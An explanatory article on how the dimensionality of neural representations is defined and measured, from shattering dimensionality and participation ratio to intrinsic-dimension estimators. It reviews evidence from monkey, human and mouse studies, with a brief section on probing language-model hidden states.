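# Representational dimensionality as a measure of cognition in brains and artificial networks

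## What dimensionality means and how it is measured

The dimensionality of a neural representation is the number of independent ways the activity of a population of neurons varies across situations. A thousand neurons could vary in a thousand independent ways, but many of them usually rise and fall together, so far fewer patterns describe most of the population's activity. The same definition applies to artificial neural networks, with simple computing units in place of neurons.

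In the early 2000s, neuroscientists began to notice that a handful of shared components accounted for most of the activity of dozens to hundreds of recorded neurons. They saw this in circuits as different as the locust smell system and the primate prefrontal cortex, which is involved in rules, planning and short-term memory. Perich recounts in *Dimensionality—neuroscience’s red herring?* (2026) how larger recordings in mice have since challenged that picture, because nearly every neuron was needed to capture the population's responses. Some researchers now link good performance to high dimensionality and others to low. They disagree partly because "dimensionality" refers to several quantities, which can take quite different values on the same recording.

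### Patterns of activity as points

In a recording of three neurons, the firing rates at any moment, say 5, 12 and 0 spikes per second, are the coordinates of a point in a space with three axes. A recording of N neurons gives a space with N axes, called the *activity space*. Each pattern of activity is one point in this space, and similar patterns lie close together.

The simplest model of how another neuron might use these patterns is the *linear readout*, which multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight, adds the products and outputs yes if the sum exceeds a threshold. This divides the activity space with a flat boundary (a line for two neurons, a plane for three) and sorts the points by the side on which they fall.

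What a linear readout can distinguish depends on how the points are arranged. Four stimuli, combining two colours with two shapes, are enough to show this. The stimuli follow an illustration in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues, 2024), but the activities below are invented.

| Stimulus | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
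|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red triangle | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue triangle | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Neuron A tracks colour and neuron B tracks shape, so without neuron C the four points are the corners of a square. A readout for colour needs a weight of 1 on A, a weight of 0 on B and a threshold of 0.5. A readout for shape swaps the weights.

Now suppose the readout must answer yes to the red triangle and the blue circle and no to the other two. This rule is called XOR, short for "exclusive or". The answer depends on the combination of the two features, and neither feature alone helps predict it. No choice of weights on A and B can implement this rule. The red circle evokes no activity and must get a no, so the threshold cannot be negative. B's weight must exceed the threshold for the red triangle to get a yes, and A's weight must exceed it for the blue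 circle to get a yes. But then the sum of the two weights also exceeds the threshold, so the blue triangle wrongly gets a yes. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) trained monkeys on an XOR rule in which a reward followed a blue square or a green diamond, but not a blue diamond or a green square.

With neuron C added, weights of 1, 1 and −4 on the three neurons give sums of 0, 1, 1 and 0, so a threshold of 0.5 separates the XOR pairs. C makes this possible because it has *nonlinear mixed selectivity*, which *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* describes as an interaction effect, in which the response to a combination of features is not the sum of the responses to each feature. C does not fire for blue alone or a triangle alone, but fires for a blue triangle. A neuron that fired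 at 2 for blue, 1 for a triangle and 3 for both would also mix the features, but linearly. Adding any number of such linear neurons tilts or stretches the square but leaves it flat. C lifts one corner out of the plane, and when four points do not share a plane, a flat boundary can separate any two of them from the other two.

Representations also differ in how well a readout trained on some conditions works on new ones. Suppose a readout is trained to tell circles from triangles on red stimuli only, then tested on blue ones. On the square, it works without further training, because the step from circle to triangle points the same way for both colours. If the four points were placed at random, it would do no better than chance on the blue stimuli. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, call a variable *abstract* when a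 readout trained to decode it in some conditions also decodes it correctly in others. They measure this with cross-condition generalization performance, which is the readout's accuracy averaged over all the ways of choosing training and test conditions.

A representation can be abstract and still have a readable XOR. When C's response is 0.5, a shape readout trained on either colour still works on the other. If C's response rises to 2, this fails, because a readout trained on the blue stimuli would rely mostly on C, which separates them best. It would then misclassify the red triangle, for which C is silent. In simulations, Bernardi and colleagues found that a surprisingly wide range of such distortions of a square keeps both properties.

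Their measure of how many different questions a linear readout can answer is *shattering dimensionality*. List every way of splitting the conditions into two groups of equal size, train a linear readout on each split, test it on trials held out from training, and average the accuracies:

shattering dimensionality = (accuracy on split 1 + … + accuracy on split M) / M

For c conditions, the number of splits, M, is half the number of ways to choose c/2 items from c. Four conditions give 3 splits (colour, shape and XOR), and eight give 35. On the flat square, a readout can reach 100% accuracy on colour and on shape. If it reaches only 50% on XOR, which is chance, the shattering dimensionality is 83%. With C included and little noise, it rises to 100%. The measure is an accuracy, running from about 50% to 100%, so it can't be compared directly with a count of axes. A related, earlier measure counts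 the separable groupings instead. "High" and "low" are also relative. Bernardi and colleagues describe the square's score as high but not maximal, while Fascianelli and colleagues use the same square to illustrate low shattering dimensionality.

### Ambient, embedding and intrinsic dimensionality

Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, distinguish three quantities that "dimensionality" can refer to. *Ambient dimensionality* is the number of axes of the activity space. This equals the number of recorded neurons, so it depends on the recording and not on the activity. *Embedding dimensionality* is the number of straight axes needed to contain the activity patterns that occur. *Intrinsic dimensionality* is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on the surface where those patterns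 lie, whether the surface is flat or curved.

Their example is a ring. One angle locates any point on it, so its intrinsic dimensionality is one. A flat ring fits in a plane, so its embedding dimensionality is two. A ring warped like a twisted elastic band needs three or more axes, though one angle still locates any point on it. They cite a real case from head-direction cells in mice, which are neurons whose firing depends on which way the animal is facing. The joint activity of these cells follows a ring so contorted that its embedding dimensionality far exceeds one.

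The coloured shapes give a similar result if they vary continuously. Suppose colour ranges from red to blue, shape ranges from circle to triangle, and neuron C fires at half the product of the firing rates of A and B. The activity patterns then form a saddle-shaped sheet. Colour and shape are enough to locate any stimulus on the sheet, but the sheet spans three dimensions. The nonlinear neuron has raised the embedding dimensionality without adding information about the stimulus.

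Researchers often call such a surface a *neural manifold*. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026), in *The geometry of cognition*, would reserve the term for structure that recurs across sessions or animals, has a shape that flat projections miss, and demonstrably constrains the activity. They prefer "subspace" for a flat region found by a linear method.

All three quantities appear together in the grid cell recordings that Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) report in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*. A grid cell in the rat's entorhinal cortex fires at many places in a room, and those places form a hexagonal lattice. Cells in the same group, or module, have lattices with the same spacing and orientation but different offsets. Gardner and colleagues recorded from rats as they foraged for crumbs in a box 1.5 metres square. The module they illustrate most fully had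 149 grid cells, so its activity space has 149 axes.

They first reduced the activity to six linear components, choosing six because the rat's position predicted the first six much better than the later ones. To find the shape of the cloud of points in those six dimensions, they grew a ball around every point and recorded the holes that appeared as the balls merged and how long each hole lasted. A torus, the surface of a doughnut, should produce one connected piece, two loops and one enclosed cavity. All six modules showed exactly these features in the open box, and the features lasted longer than any in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data. Two angles, one for each loop, specify where each activity pattern lies on the torus.

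A torus makes sense for cells of this kind because their lattice repeats in two independent directions. If the rat walks one lattice step in either direction, the module returns to the pattern it started from. The figure of six can also be explained, at least for an idealised lattice. A hexagonal pattern is a sum of three waves running across the floor at 60 degrees to one another. Shifting each wave to an arbitrary offset takes a sine and a cosine, so the three waves need six components.

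The dimensionality of these grid cells is therefore more than 100, about six, or two, depending on the definition. Perich calls all three answers valid and warns against treating any single notion of dimensionality as a full account of neural computation. The two-dimensional structure, a torus, does not simply reflect the rat's surroundings. Gardner and colleagues found it during dreaming sleep in five of the six modules, and *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports it in head-fixed mice running on a wheel, who can move only along a line. The source of the torus is less settled. Gardner and colleagues point to the wiring among the cells, while di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology*, found that rhythmic activity plays a key role in producing it.

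### Counting the directions that carry variance

Most published estimates of embedding dimensionality start from principal component analysis. The procedure subtracts each neuron's mean activity, then computes the covariance of every pair of neurons, which is the average product of their deviations from the mean. It uses the resulting covariance matrix to find a set of perpendicular axes. The first axis points in the direction in which the cloud of points spreads most, the second in the direction of greatest remaining spread, and so on. The variance λₖ measures the spread along axis k.

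Suppose a recording has variances of 8, 1 and 1 along three axes and none along any other, so its data points form a cloud shaped roughly like a cigar. Its *rank*, the number of axes with any variance, is 3. That seems too high for a cloud that varies mostly along one axis, and the other measures differ in how they discount the axes with little variance.

The commonest method sets a threshold and counts the components needed to reach it:

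components at 90% = the smallest K for which (λ₁ + … + λ_K) / (sum of all λ) ≥ 0.9

The three components here explain 80%, 10% and 10% of the variance, so the first two reach 90%. The method suits an analyst who must decide how many components to keep for later steps. Its weakness is that the result depends on the chosen threshold. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* (Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues, 2026) lists 80, 90, 95 and 99% as typical choices, which would give one, two, three and three components on these data.

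The *participation ratio* needs no threshold:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

For the example, the participation ratio is 10² / (64 + 1 + 1) = 100/66, or about 1.5. Squaring gives more weight to the strong directions, so a weak one adds little. If n directions carry equal variance and the rest carry none, the ratio is exactly n. It need not be a whole number, and researchers can compare it across recordings.

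*Effective rank* comes from signal processing. Roy and Vetterli, in *The effective rank*, wanted a version of rank that varies smoothly, because numerical optimisation handles whole-number quantities badly. Applied to variances, their definition turns each one into a share, pₖ = λₖ / (sum of all λ), takes the entropy of the shares, which is a measure of how evenly they spread, and then the exponential:

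effective rank = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …)

Shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.64, and the exponential of that gives an effective rank of about 1.9. Roy and Vetterli proved that effective rank never exceeds ordinary rank and equals it only when all the non-zero shares are equal. The participation ratio never exceeds the effective rank computed from the same shares.

The table applies these measures to three sets of variances. The last column adds 97 directions with a variance of 0.01 each, which is what faint noise might add to a recording of 100 neurons.

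| Measure | 8, 1, 1 | Three equal variances | 8, 1, 1 and faint noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components at 90% | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Participation ratio | 1.5 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Effective rank | 1.9 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Rank | 3 | 3 | 100 |

Noise that makes up less than a tenth of the total variance multiplies the rank by 33 and nearly doubles the effective rank, but barely changes the participation ratio. Two published dimensionality estimates may therefore differ only because their formulas differ.

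Roy and Vetterli define effective rank on the singular values of a matrix, so the result depends on which matrix is used. The singular values of a covariance matrix are the variances, which give an effective rank of 1.9. The singular values of the mean-subtracted activity matrix are proportional to the square roots of the variances, which are more even and give 2.6. *Why all roads don't lead to Rome* (Ghosh, Chorghay and colleagues, 2025) used the variances to compute effective rank for areas of the human visual cortex and for artificial networks that classify images. The brain data came from fMRI, a form of brain imaging that infers neural activity from blood oxygen in small volumes called voxels.

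### Estimating dimensionality from distances

These formulas count the straight axes that a cloud of points fills. They don't account for curvature, so they would never give a value of two for the grid cells. According to *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, the number of linear dimensions grows at least exponentially with the intrinsic dimensionality for several common kinds of neural code, so the two can differ widely.

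Estimates of intrinsic dimensionality use the distances between points instead. If points are spread evenly along a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbours within it. On a surface, the number quadruples, and on a D-dimensional manifold it is multiplied by 2 to the power D. D can therefore be calculated from how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. The estimates use only the nearest neighbours, and a smooth curved surface is almost flat over such short distances, so its curvature has little effect on the result.

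*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Laio, Facco and colleagues, 2017) presents the simplest version, which uses two neighbours per point. For each point, the method divides the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest, giving a ratio μ. If the points are evenly dense over that short range, the probability that μ exceeds some value x is x to the power −D, where D is the intrinsic dimension. The average of ln μ over all points is then 1/D, so an average of 0.5 indicates two dimensions.

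With more neighbours per point, the same reasoning yields a separate estimate around each one, its *local intrinsic dimension*. Let r₁, r₂, … r_K be the distances from a point to its K nearest neighbours. Then:

local intrinsic dimension = 1 / (average of ln(r_K / rₖ) over k = 1 to K − 1)

Three neighbours are too few in practice, but they show how the formula behaves. Neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give an estimate of about 1.0, while neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4 give about 4.7. The second estimate is higher because, in many dimensions, most of the space near a point is at the outer edge of its neighbourhood, so its neighbours lie at similar distances. Averaging over points gives a single figure for the whole set. *Hippocampal Ripple Diversity organises Neuronal Reactivation Dynamics in the Offline Brain* uses a related method with angles instead of distances. It assigns a local value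 to each ripple, a brief burst of fast activity in the hippocampus, from the 50 most similar ripples, and then averages these values over a session of rest or sleep.

These estimators have troubles of their own. Fadanni and colleagues trained an artificial network of 256 recurrent units (units that feed back onto one another) to respond in the direction of a stimulus as soon as it appeared. Its activity traced out a bent cone, on which two coordinates, the time within the trial and the angle of the response, should locate every pattern. Four methods gave four readings:

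- 2.35 from their own method, which makes estimates in small neighbourhoods and throws out the curved ones;
- 3.34 from the neighbour formula above, fitted to all the points together;
- 7 from a linear method that keeps the components with more variance than shuffled data would show;
- 7.03 from the two-neighbour ratio.

The last of these was caused by noise rather than a flaw in the idea. Two nearest neighbours can lie so close that random noise, which points in every direction, determines the distance between them. When Fadanni and colleagues thinned out the data so that neighbours lay further apart, the two-neighbour estimate fell to 2.05.

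High estimates are harder to correct because the amount of data needed grows quickly with dimension. Halving the typical distance between neighbours takes four times as many points on a surface and about a thousand times as many in ten dimensions. Methods based on neighbour distances therefore tend to underestimate dimensionality when the true value is above about ten. A local intrinsic dimension of 12 from a modest sample is best used for comparison with other values obtained in the same way.

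### Dimensionality belongs to a set of patterns

Every quantity above describes a set of activity patterns, because a single pattern is a point, with no spread or neighbours. Even the local intrinsic dimension, which is defined at one point, depends entirely on the points around it. An analyst can therefore change the measured dimensionality by changing which patterns are in the set.

The coloured shapes are a small example of this effect. The responses of neurons A and B to all four stimuli span two dimensions. Without the blue stimuli, the responses to the other two span only one, even though the neurons have not changed.

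The number of points also limits the measured dimensionality, because n points span at most n − 1 dimensions once the analyst subtracts their mean. An analysis of condition averages from an experiment with eight conditions can therefore yield at most seven dimensions, regardless of the dimensionality of the underlying brain activity. In *Dimensionality, information and learning in prefrontal cortex*, one matrix of average responses had only 192 independent dimensions, so the first 192 components had to explain all its variance. For a second matrix, built from differences between pairs of those averages, the first 96 components had to do so.

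Measured dimensionality also depends on whether responses are averaged, because the mean response to each condition leaves out the variation between trials. The set of responses can also include time, as in the network with the cone-shaped manifold, where one of the two coordinates was the time within the trial. Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016), in *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, recorded from the sensory cortex of alert rats and found that dimensionality grew in proportion to the number of neurons in the analysis. It grew faster between trials than during a stimulus, so the difference between the two states also depended on the number of neurons. Two laboratories may therefore report different dimensionalities for the same brain area because of any of these choices, even if the brain activity doesn't differ.

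### Hidden states and probes

In a language model, the patterns are *hidden states*. The model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, often thousands of numbers long. This list is the token's hidden state, a point in an activity space with one axis per number. All the measures above apply to hidden states unchanged.

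To find out what hidden states encode, researchers train a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a hidden state as input and predicts a property of the text, such as whether a statement is true. A linear probe is the same thing as the linear readout in the coloured shapes example. The model's weights stay frozen while the probe is trained, so the probe can only use information already in the hidden states. Researchers use much the same method on image networks. Ghosh and colleagues froze a trained network and fitted one linear layer to its final features to see how well objects could be named from those features.

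A successful probe shows that a weighted sum can extract the information, but not that the network itself relies on that sum. Jazayeri and Ostojic express the same reservation about linear readouts of higher brain areas.

A trained probe can classify a single hidden state, whereas a dimensionality measure requires a set of them. For a language model, the set may come from the tokens of one answer, the last tokens of a thousand different answers, or a state's nearest neighbours in a stored collection. These choices can give very different results. The hidden states of a 12-token sentence at one layer span at most 11 dimensions around their mean, even if each is a list of 4,000 numbers, and a longer sentence can score higher simply because it has more tokens.

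## The case that high dimensionality supports flexible thought

According to one influential view, high dimensionality makes thought flexible. A neuron that reads from a high-dimensional population can take on many tasks by changing its own weights, without any change to the population. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) make this case in *Why neurons mix* for the prefrontal cortex and other areas involved in complex behaviour.

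Training a monkey on a demanding task engages about 40% of randomly sampled prefrontal neurons. If each of those neurons served only that task, two or three tasks would use up the whole region. Fusi and colleagues conclude from this that the same neurons serve many tasks, and they argue that nonlinear mixed selectivity lets them do so.

### Counting what a linear readout can do

The argument rests on how many groupings a linear readout can make, where a grouping is any assignment of yes or no to every condition. The four coloured shapes have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 groupings. The table shows how many of these a linear readout can make from neurons A and B alone, and how many it can make from A, B and C, which fires only for the blue triangle.

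| Grouping | Number | From A and B | From A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer for all four | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One stimulus against the other three | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Red against blue, or circle against triangle | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| XOR | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 14 | 16 |

The total of 14 is one case of a formula that the information theorist Thomas Cover published in 1965. It applies to c points in d dimensions, provided that they avoid special alignments, such as three points on one line in a plane:

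groupings = 2 × [1 + (c − 1 choose 1) + (c − 1 choose 2) + … + (c − 1 choose d)]

Here "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k items from n. Four points on a plane give 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. A third dimension adds one more term, giving 2 × (1 + 3 + 3 + 1) = 16.

Adding the points one at a time shows where the formula comes from. The red circle, the red triangle and the blue circle are three corners of the square, and a straight line can make all 8 groupings of them. When the blue triangle is added, each of these groupings extends to at least one grouping of all four stimuli, because the new point must fall on one side of the line or the other. A grouping extends to two if a line that makes it can pass exactly through the blue triangle, since moving that line slightly can then put the blue triangle on either side without regrouping the other three.

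A line that must pass through a fixed point has one less degree of freedom, so it can group the other three points in only as many ways as a single cut can group three points along a line. That number is 6, because one cut cannot separate the middle point from both ends. The total is therefore 8 + 6 = 14. The two groupings of three points that do not double when the fourth is added are those in which the red circle's answer differs from the answers for the red triangle and the blue circle. Any line that produces one of these puts the blue triangle on the opposite side from the red circle, but XOR requires them to be on the same side. In three dimensions, the same step gives 8 + 8 = 16, so every grouping is possible.

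With more conditions, the advantage of extra dimensions becomes very large. For 24 conditions, the formula gives these figures:

| Dimensions the 24 conditions span | Groupings a linear readout can make | Share of all groupings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 554 | 0.003% |
| 5 | 89,104 | 0.5% |
| 11 | 8,388,608 | 50% |
| 23 | 16,777,216 | 100% |

High dimensionality supports flexibility by making more groupings of situations separable. Learning a new rule about familiar situations often means learning a new grouping of them. If the population already makes that grouping separable, the animal only has to adjust the weights of a readout. Otherwise, the population's responses have to change, which could disrupt every other readout that depends on them.

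### Why specialised neurons fall short

Neurons that each track one variable cannot produce many dimensions, however many neurons there are. A variable with ten values contributes at most nine dimensions, because ten points span at most nine. Two such variables contribute at most 18, but they combine into 100 conditions, which could span 99 dimensions. Neurons that add the two variables together don't raise the limit of 18, for the same reason that a linear neuron leaves the square of coloured shapes flat.

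Specialised neurons may still hold all the information a task requires. Fusi and colleagues compare this to the retina, which contains everything an animal needs to recognise an object, although extracting it takes the whole visual system. As a conservative standard, they treat information as directly usable by the next stage if a linear readout can extract it.

High dimensionality requires both nonlinear mixed selectivity and neurons that differ from one another. A hundred copies of neuron C would add only one dimension to the square, the same as a single copy. Random connections are an easy way to produce this variety, because they give each neuron its own mixture of inputs. Fusi and colleagues point to the fruit fly's smell system, where the wiring between two stages suggests that the insect expands dimensionality this way.

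Noise can inflate the count. If the responses to the four shapes vary from trial to trial, the points in any one set of trials will usually lie off the plane, and a readout may separate the XOR pairs. It will fail on the next set of trials, because the noise will be different. Fusi and colleagues therefore count only the groupings that the readout can also separate on trials not used to train it.

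### Monkeys remembering two objects

The main evidence for this view comes from an experiment that the same three researchers published with four colleagues in 2013. Two monkeys watched a screen that showed one object and then another, with a delay after each. In blocks of recognition trials, the monkey then saw a test sequence and had to release a bar if it matched the original. In blocks of recall trials, it saw three objects at once and had to look at the two it remembered, in the order they had appeared.

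The first object was one of four, the second was one of the remaining three, and there were two types of task, which made 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions. The team analysed 237 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex. Many had nonlinear mixed selectivity. One neuron responded to a particular object when it came first, and more strongly in recognition blocks. Another responded mostly to two of the objects when they came second, but only in recall blocks and after a particular first object.

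To find out how much information lay in such combinations, Rigotti and his coauthors removed the simple kind of selectivity by adding noise to each neuron's responses. The noise made the neuron's average response the same in recall and recognition trials but preserved the differences between individual conditions. No single neuron then distinguished the two tasks on average, but a linear readout of the whole population could still tell them apart. Its accuracy started at chance and rose as the trial went on and the monkey had more to remember.

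They then measured dimensionality by estimating how many of the 16.8 million groupings a linear readout could make reliably on held-out trials:

dimensionality = log₂ (number of groupings)

The maximum for 24 conditions is 24 rather than 23 because this count includes one extra dimension for the points' offset from the origin. The logarithm equals the number of axes only at the maximum, so lower values are most useful when compared with one another.

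As the readout drew on more neurons, the estimated dimensionality for the second delay rose and levelled off near 24. For populations larger than the 237 recorded neurons, the team created extra neurons by swapping object labels, so that a real neuron's response to one object became a new neuron's response to another. They checked that this did not create artificial dimensions. A simulated population of specialised neurons with the same level of noise stayed below 8. This fits the limit of 8 for specialised neurons, since each of the two objects can contribute three dimensions, the task one, and the offset one. The two populations differed by several orders of magnitude in the number of available groupings.

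The monkeys needed very few of those groupings to do the task. Rigotti and his coauthors argue that the brain supports millions because behaviour is only a small part of what a circuit computes. In a network whose neurons feed back onto one another, each neuron is also a readout of the others and must produce the right activity at every moment of the trial. Each moment requires its own grouping of the network's states. They also trained a simulated neuron to perform an imaginary task from the recorded activity, to show that the representation could support tasks the monkeys had never trained on.

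### What changed when the monkeys made mistakes

If correct behaviour depends on high dimensionality, dimensionality should fall when the animal is about to make a mistake. The team tested this on recall trials, because the monkeys made too few errors in recognition trials. The recall task has 12 conditions, so dimensionality can be at most 12. There were enough error trials to make the comparison for 121 neurons. During the second delay, before the monkey responded, dimensionality was close to 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials.

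The recordings rule out the obvious explanation, that the monkey had forgotten one of the objects. The researchers trained a readout to identify the objects on correct trials, and it performed just as well on error trials as on new correct trials. They checked that the readout had not reached its ceiling in both cases. Differences in the number of trials, in average firing rates and in the variability of single neurons could not account for the fall in dimensionality.

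To locate the cause, they split each neuron's responses into a linear and a nonlinear part. The linear part is the best prediction from adding up separate effects of the first object, the second object and the task. The nonlinear part is the remainder. In the example of the coloured shapes, neuron C's activity of 0.5 for the blue triangle alone would have a linear part, because C fires more for blue than for red on average, and a nonlinear part that depends on the combination of colour and shape.

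When the researchers removed the linear part of every neuron's response, correct trials still had higher dimensionality than error trials. When they removed the nonlinear part instead, the difference became negligible. So the memories of individual objects were intact on error trials, but the responses to their combinations had weakened. A readout that depended on those responses would have received a weaker signal.

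This result is more specific than a correlation between dimensionality and success, but it is still correlational. Nobody lowered the dimensionality of the monkeys' neural activity to see whether errors followed. A lapse of attention could weaken the nonlinear responses and separately cause the errors. The researchers speculate that influences unrelated to the task disturb the mixing. In their theoretical analysis, neurons with strong nonlinear selectivity are more sensitive to such influences than specialised neurons, so the most useful part of the code would also be the most easily disrupted.

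Fusi and colleagues cite evidence that dimensionality in frontal areas collapses on error trials in rodents too. In another experiment they cite, a moderate dose of amphetamine increased the separation of the high-dimensional components of prefrontal activity, and higher doses reversed the effect. Giving a drug is closer to a causal test than comparing trials, although amphetamine changes much else in the brain.

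The 2013 results do not show that complex behaviour requires high dimensionality. Rigotti and his coauthors state that it is "not strictly necessary" for rich dynamics or complex tasks, and that its benefit is to make the design of local circuits much simpler. A more complex readout could solve XOR from the flat square by using two intermediate neurons, one firing only for the red triangle and the other only for the blue circle, to drive a third. The branches of a single neuron might do the same job, since they can combine their inputs nonlinearly before the cell body adds them up. The researchers accept that such processes may matter, but their recordings count against the idea that all the important mixing happens inside single cells, because in that case the firing rates could have stayed low-dimensional.

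### People learning what shapes are worth

In 2019, a team based mainly at the University of Pennsylvania looked for the same relationship in human learning. Twenty adults learned the monetary values of 12 unfamiliar shapes over four consecutive days. In the learning phase, they saw two shapes at a time, chose the one they thought was worth more and received feedback. They then saw the shapes one by one and judged whether each was among the six most valuable or the six least.

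The researchers used fMRI scans from this second phase. They averaged the signal within each of 83 brain regions, so every presentation of a shape became a point in a space with 83 axes. Their "separability dimension" is essentially shattering dimensionality, except that it also includes splits into groups of unequal size. To keep the computation manageable, they analyzed four shapes at a time, using 20 different sets.

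People who judged the values more accurately on the first day had a higher separability dimension on the last day, with a correlation of 0.56. Higher dimensionality also went with higher accuracy across all four days, though the evidence was much weaker (P < 0.043). This link grew stronger from day to day, which suggests that learning shaped the representations.

With 20 people, a correlation of 0.56 is imprecise, and its conventional 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.80. Separability dimension also wasn't a stable trait. The average correlation between a person's accuracy on one day and another was 0.58, but the equivalent figure for separability dimension was −0.02. So although the result links dimensionality to successful learning, it doesn't show that some people have high-dimensional brains and therefore learn faster.

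In the study's most informative analysis, a control, the researchers shuffled the labels so that each brain response belonged to a randomly chosen shape, then measured separability again. After shuffling, a readout can't use real differences between the shapes, so its accuracy depends on how widely the responses scatter, whatever the cause. The researchers call this accuracy the embedding dimension, although it isn't a count of axes. The relationship reversed on this measure, with fast learners scoring lower than slow learners, especially when the analysis included many shapes.

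Fast learners therefore had more separable responses to the shapes within a more compact cloud of activity. The researchers interpret this as efficiency, because more of the variation in a fast learner's brain activity served to distinguish the shapes. The finding partly supports the view that high dimensionality is beneficial. It fits the argument of Fusi and colleagues that a readout can use only repeatable differences between conditions, but it also means that higher-dimensional brain activity is not always better. A participation ratio computed over all trials, regardless of which shape was on the screen, could be higher for slow learners.

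### People remembering faces and names

A much larger study, *Higher-dimensional neural representations predict better episodic memory* (2022), tested whether dimensionality also helps people remember. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues scanned 468 people as they studied 30 unfamiliar faces, each paired with a name. About 24 minutes later, the participants saw those faces mixed with 20 new ones. For each face, they picked one of three names or answered that the face was new.

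The main measure counts the principal components whose variance exceeds a fixed cutoff, then divides that count by the share of variance they explain. For example, 13 components that explained 65% of the variance would give a score of 20. The division rests on the assumption that some of the unexplained variance is signal. The undivided count averaged about 13 out of a possible 29 in face-selective regions and in the hippocampus.

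People with higher scores remembered more of the face-name pairs. The correlation was 0.19 for face-selective regions and 0.11 for the hippocampus, after the researchers controlled for how active the regions were. Correlations this small are statistically reliable in a sample of 468 people, but they account for only about 4% and 1% of the differences in memory between people. The scores did not correlate significantly with performance on a separate test of working memory. Sheng and colleagues conclude that dimensionality contributes to this kind of memory and not to cognitive ability in general.

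Sheng and colleagues also compared faces within each person. The ten faces whose names a participant later remembered evoked higher-dimensional activity than ten that the participant got wrong. This held only for the main measure, and they found no significant difference in any region when they used the plain count of components or the number of components needed to explain 90% of the variance. They suggest that those measures are too coarse to detect the difference. That is plausible for sets of ten faces, where a whole-number count can take few values, but the result still depends on one formula that the team devised.

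It is also unclear whether the faces were easier to tell apart in the way the theory requires. Higher dimensionality was not associated with a more distinctive and repeatable pattern for each face, and the two properties contributed separately to memory. The study is good evidence that some feature of dimensionality is associated with better memory, but weaker evidence that this feature is the range of groupings a linear readout can make.

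### A survey of the mouse cortex

Most of this evidence comes from a few brain areas or from coarse fMRI signals. The widest single-neuron test uses public recordings from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium whose member laboratories all run the same experiment. A mouse sees a pattern on the left or right of a screen and turns a wheel to bring it to the centre to earn water. In some blocks of trials, the pattern appears on one side 80% of the time, so the mouse can also learn which side to expect.

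In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) analysed about 14,000 neurons from 43 regions of the cortex. They first asked whether the neurons in each region fall into specialised groups. They estimated how strongly each neuron responded to eight variables, including the side where the pattern appeared, the animal's choice, the outcome and the animal's whisker movements. They then searched for clusters of neurons with similar response profiles and compared the results with artificial data that had the same overall spread but no clusters.

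In that first version of the analysis, only three regions were significantly clustered, and all three were primary sensory areas, the first parts of the cortex to process sight, sound and touch. Clustering can limit dimensionality because neurons that respond identically are redundant. If a region contained five groups of neurons and the neurons in each group responded identically, the region's activity could span at most five dimensions.

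Posani and colleagues then defined 16 conditions by combining two values of each of four variables, and computed the participation ratio of the average responses. This ratio rose from sensory to cognitive areas. Its correlation with a region's position in the cortical hierarchy, which the team took from a map of anatomical connections, was 0.75. Shattering dimensionality, however, was above 90% in every region, including the clustered sensory areas.

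The coloured shapes show how these two results are compatible. On the flat square, the participation ratio is 2 and a linear readout cannot compute XOR. Adding neuron C, with its weak response of 0.5, raises the participation ratio only to about 2.1, but allows a linear readout to separate the shapes into any grouping. A linear readout can use a direction with very little variance, as long as the noise along it is small. A low participation ratio is therefore poor evidence that a population lacks flexibility.

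Later versions of the work put more weight on separability. The newest, *Rarely categorical, highly separable neural representations along the cortical hierarchy* (Posani, *Nature*, 2026), reports that all the cortical regions reach maximal separability once the analysis accounts for the information each one encodes. In the accompanying press release from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, Fusi concludes, "You can reuse these high-dimensional representations for lots of different tasks."

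The survey shows that representations that could support flexible readouts are widespread, but it gives weaker evidence that the brain uses them. The mice performed one fairly simple task, and the analysis did not compare regions by how much they contributed to the animals' decisions. In 2016, Fusi and colleagues had predicted that in tasks with several relevant variables, the areas that cause the behaviour would have the highest dimensionality. If separability is at its maximum everywhere, it cannot identify those areas, at least in this task. Fusi and colleagues had also advised experimenters to use tasks complex enough for dimensionality to vary.

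Neurons may also be diverse for a more mundane reason. In The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, the neurobiologist Anne Churchland, who helped to produce the recordings, points out that a less structured brain is easier to organise because its connections don't need precise targets. High separability could then be a by-product of wiring that is easier to organise. It could still be useful to the animal, but finding it in a region would not show that flexible thought happens there.

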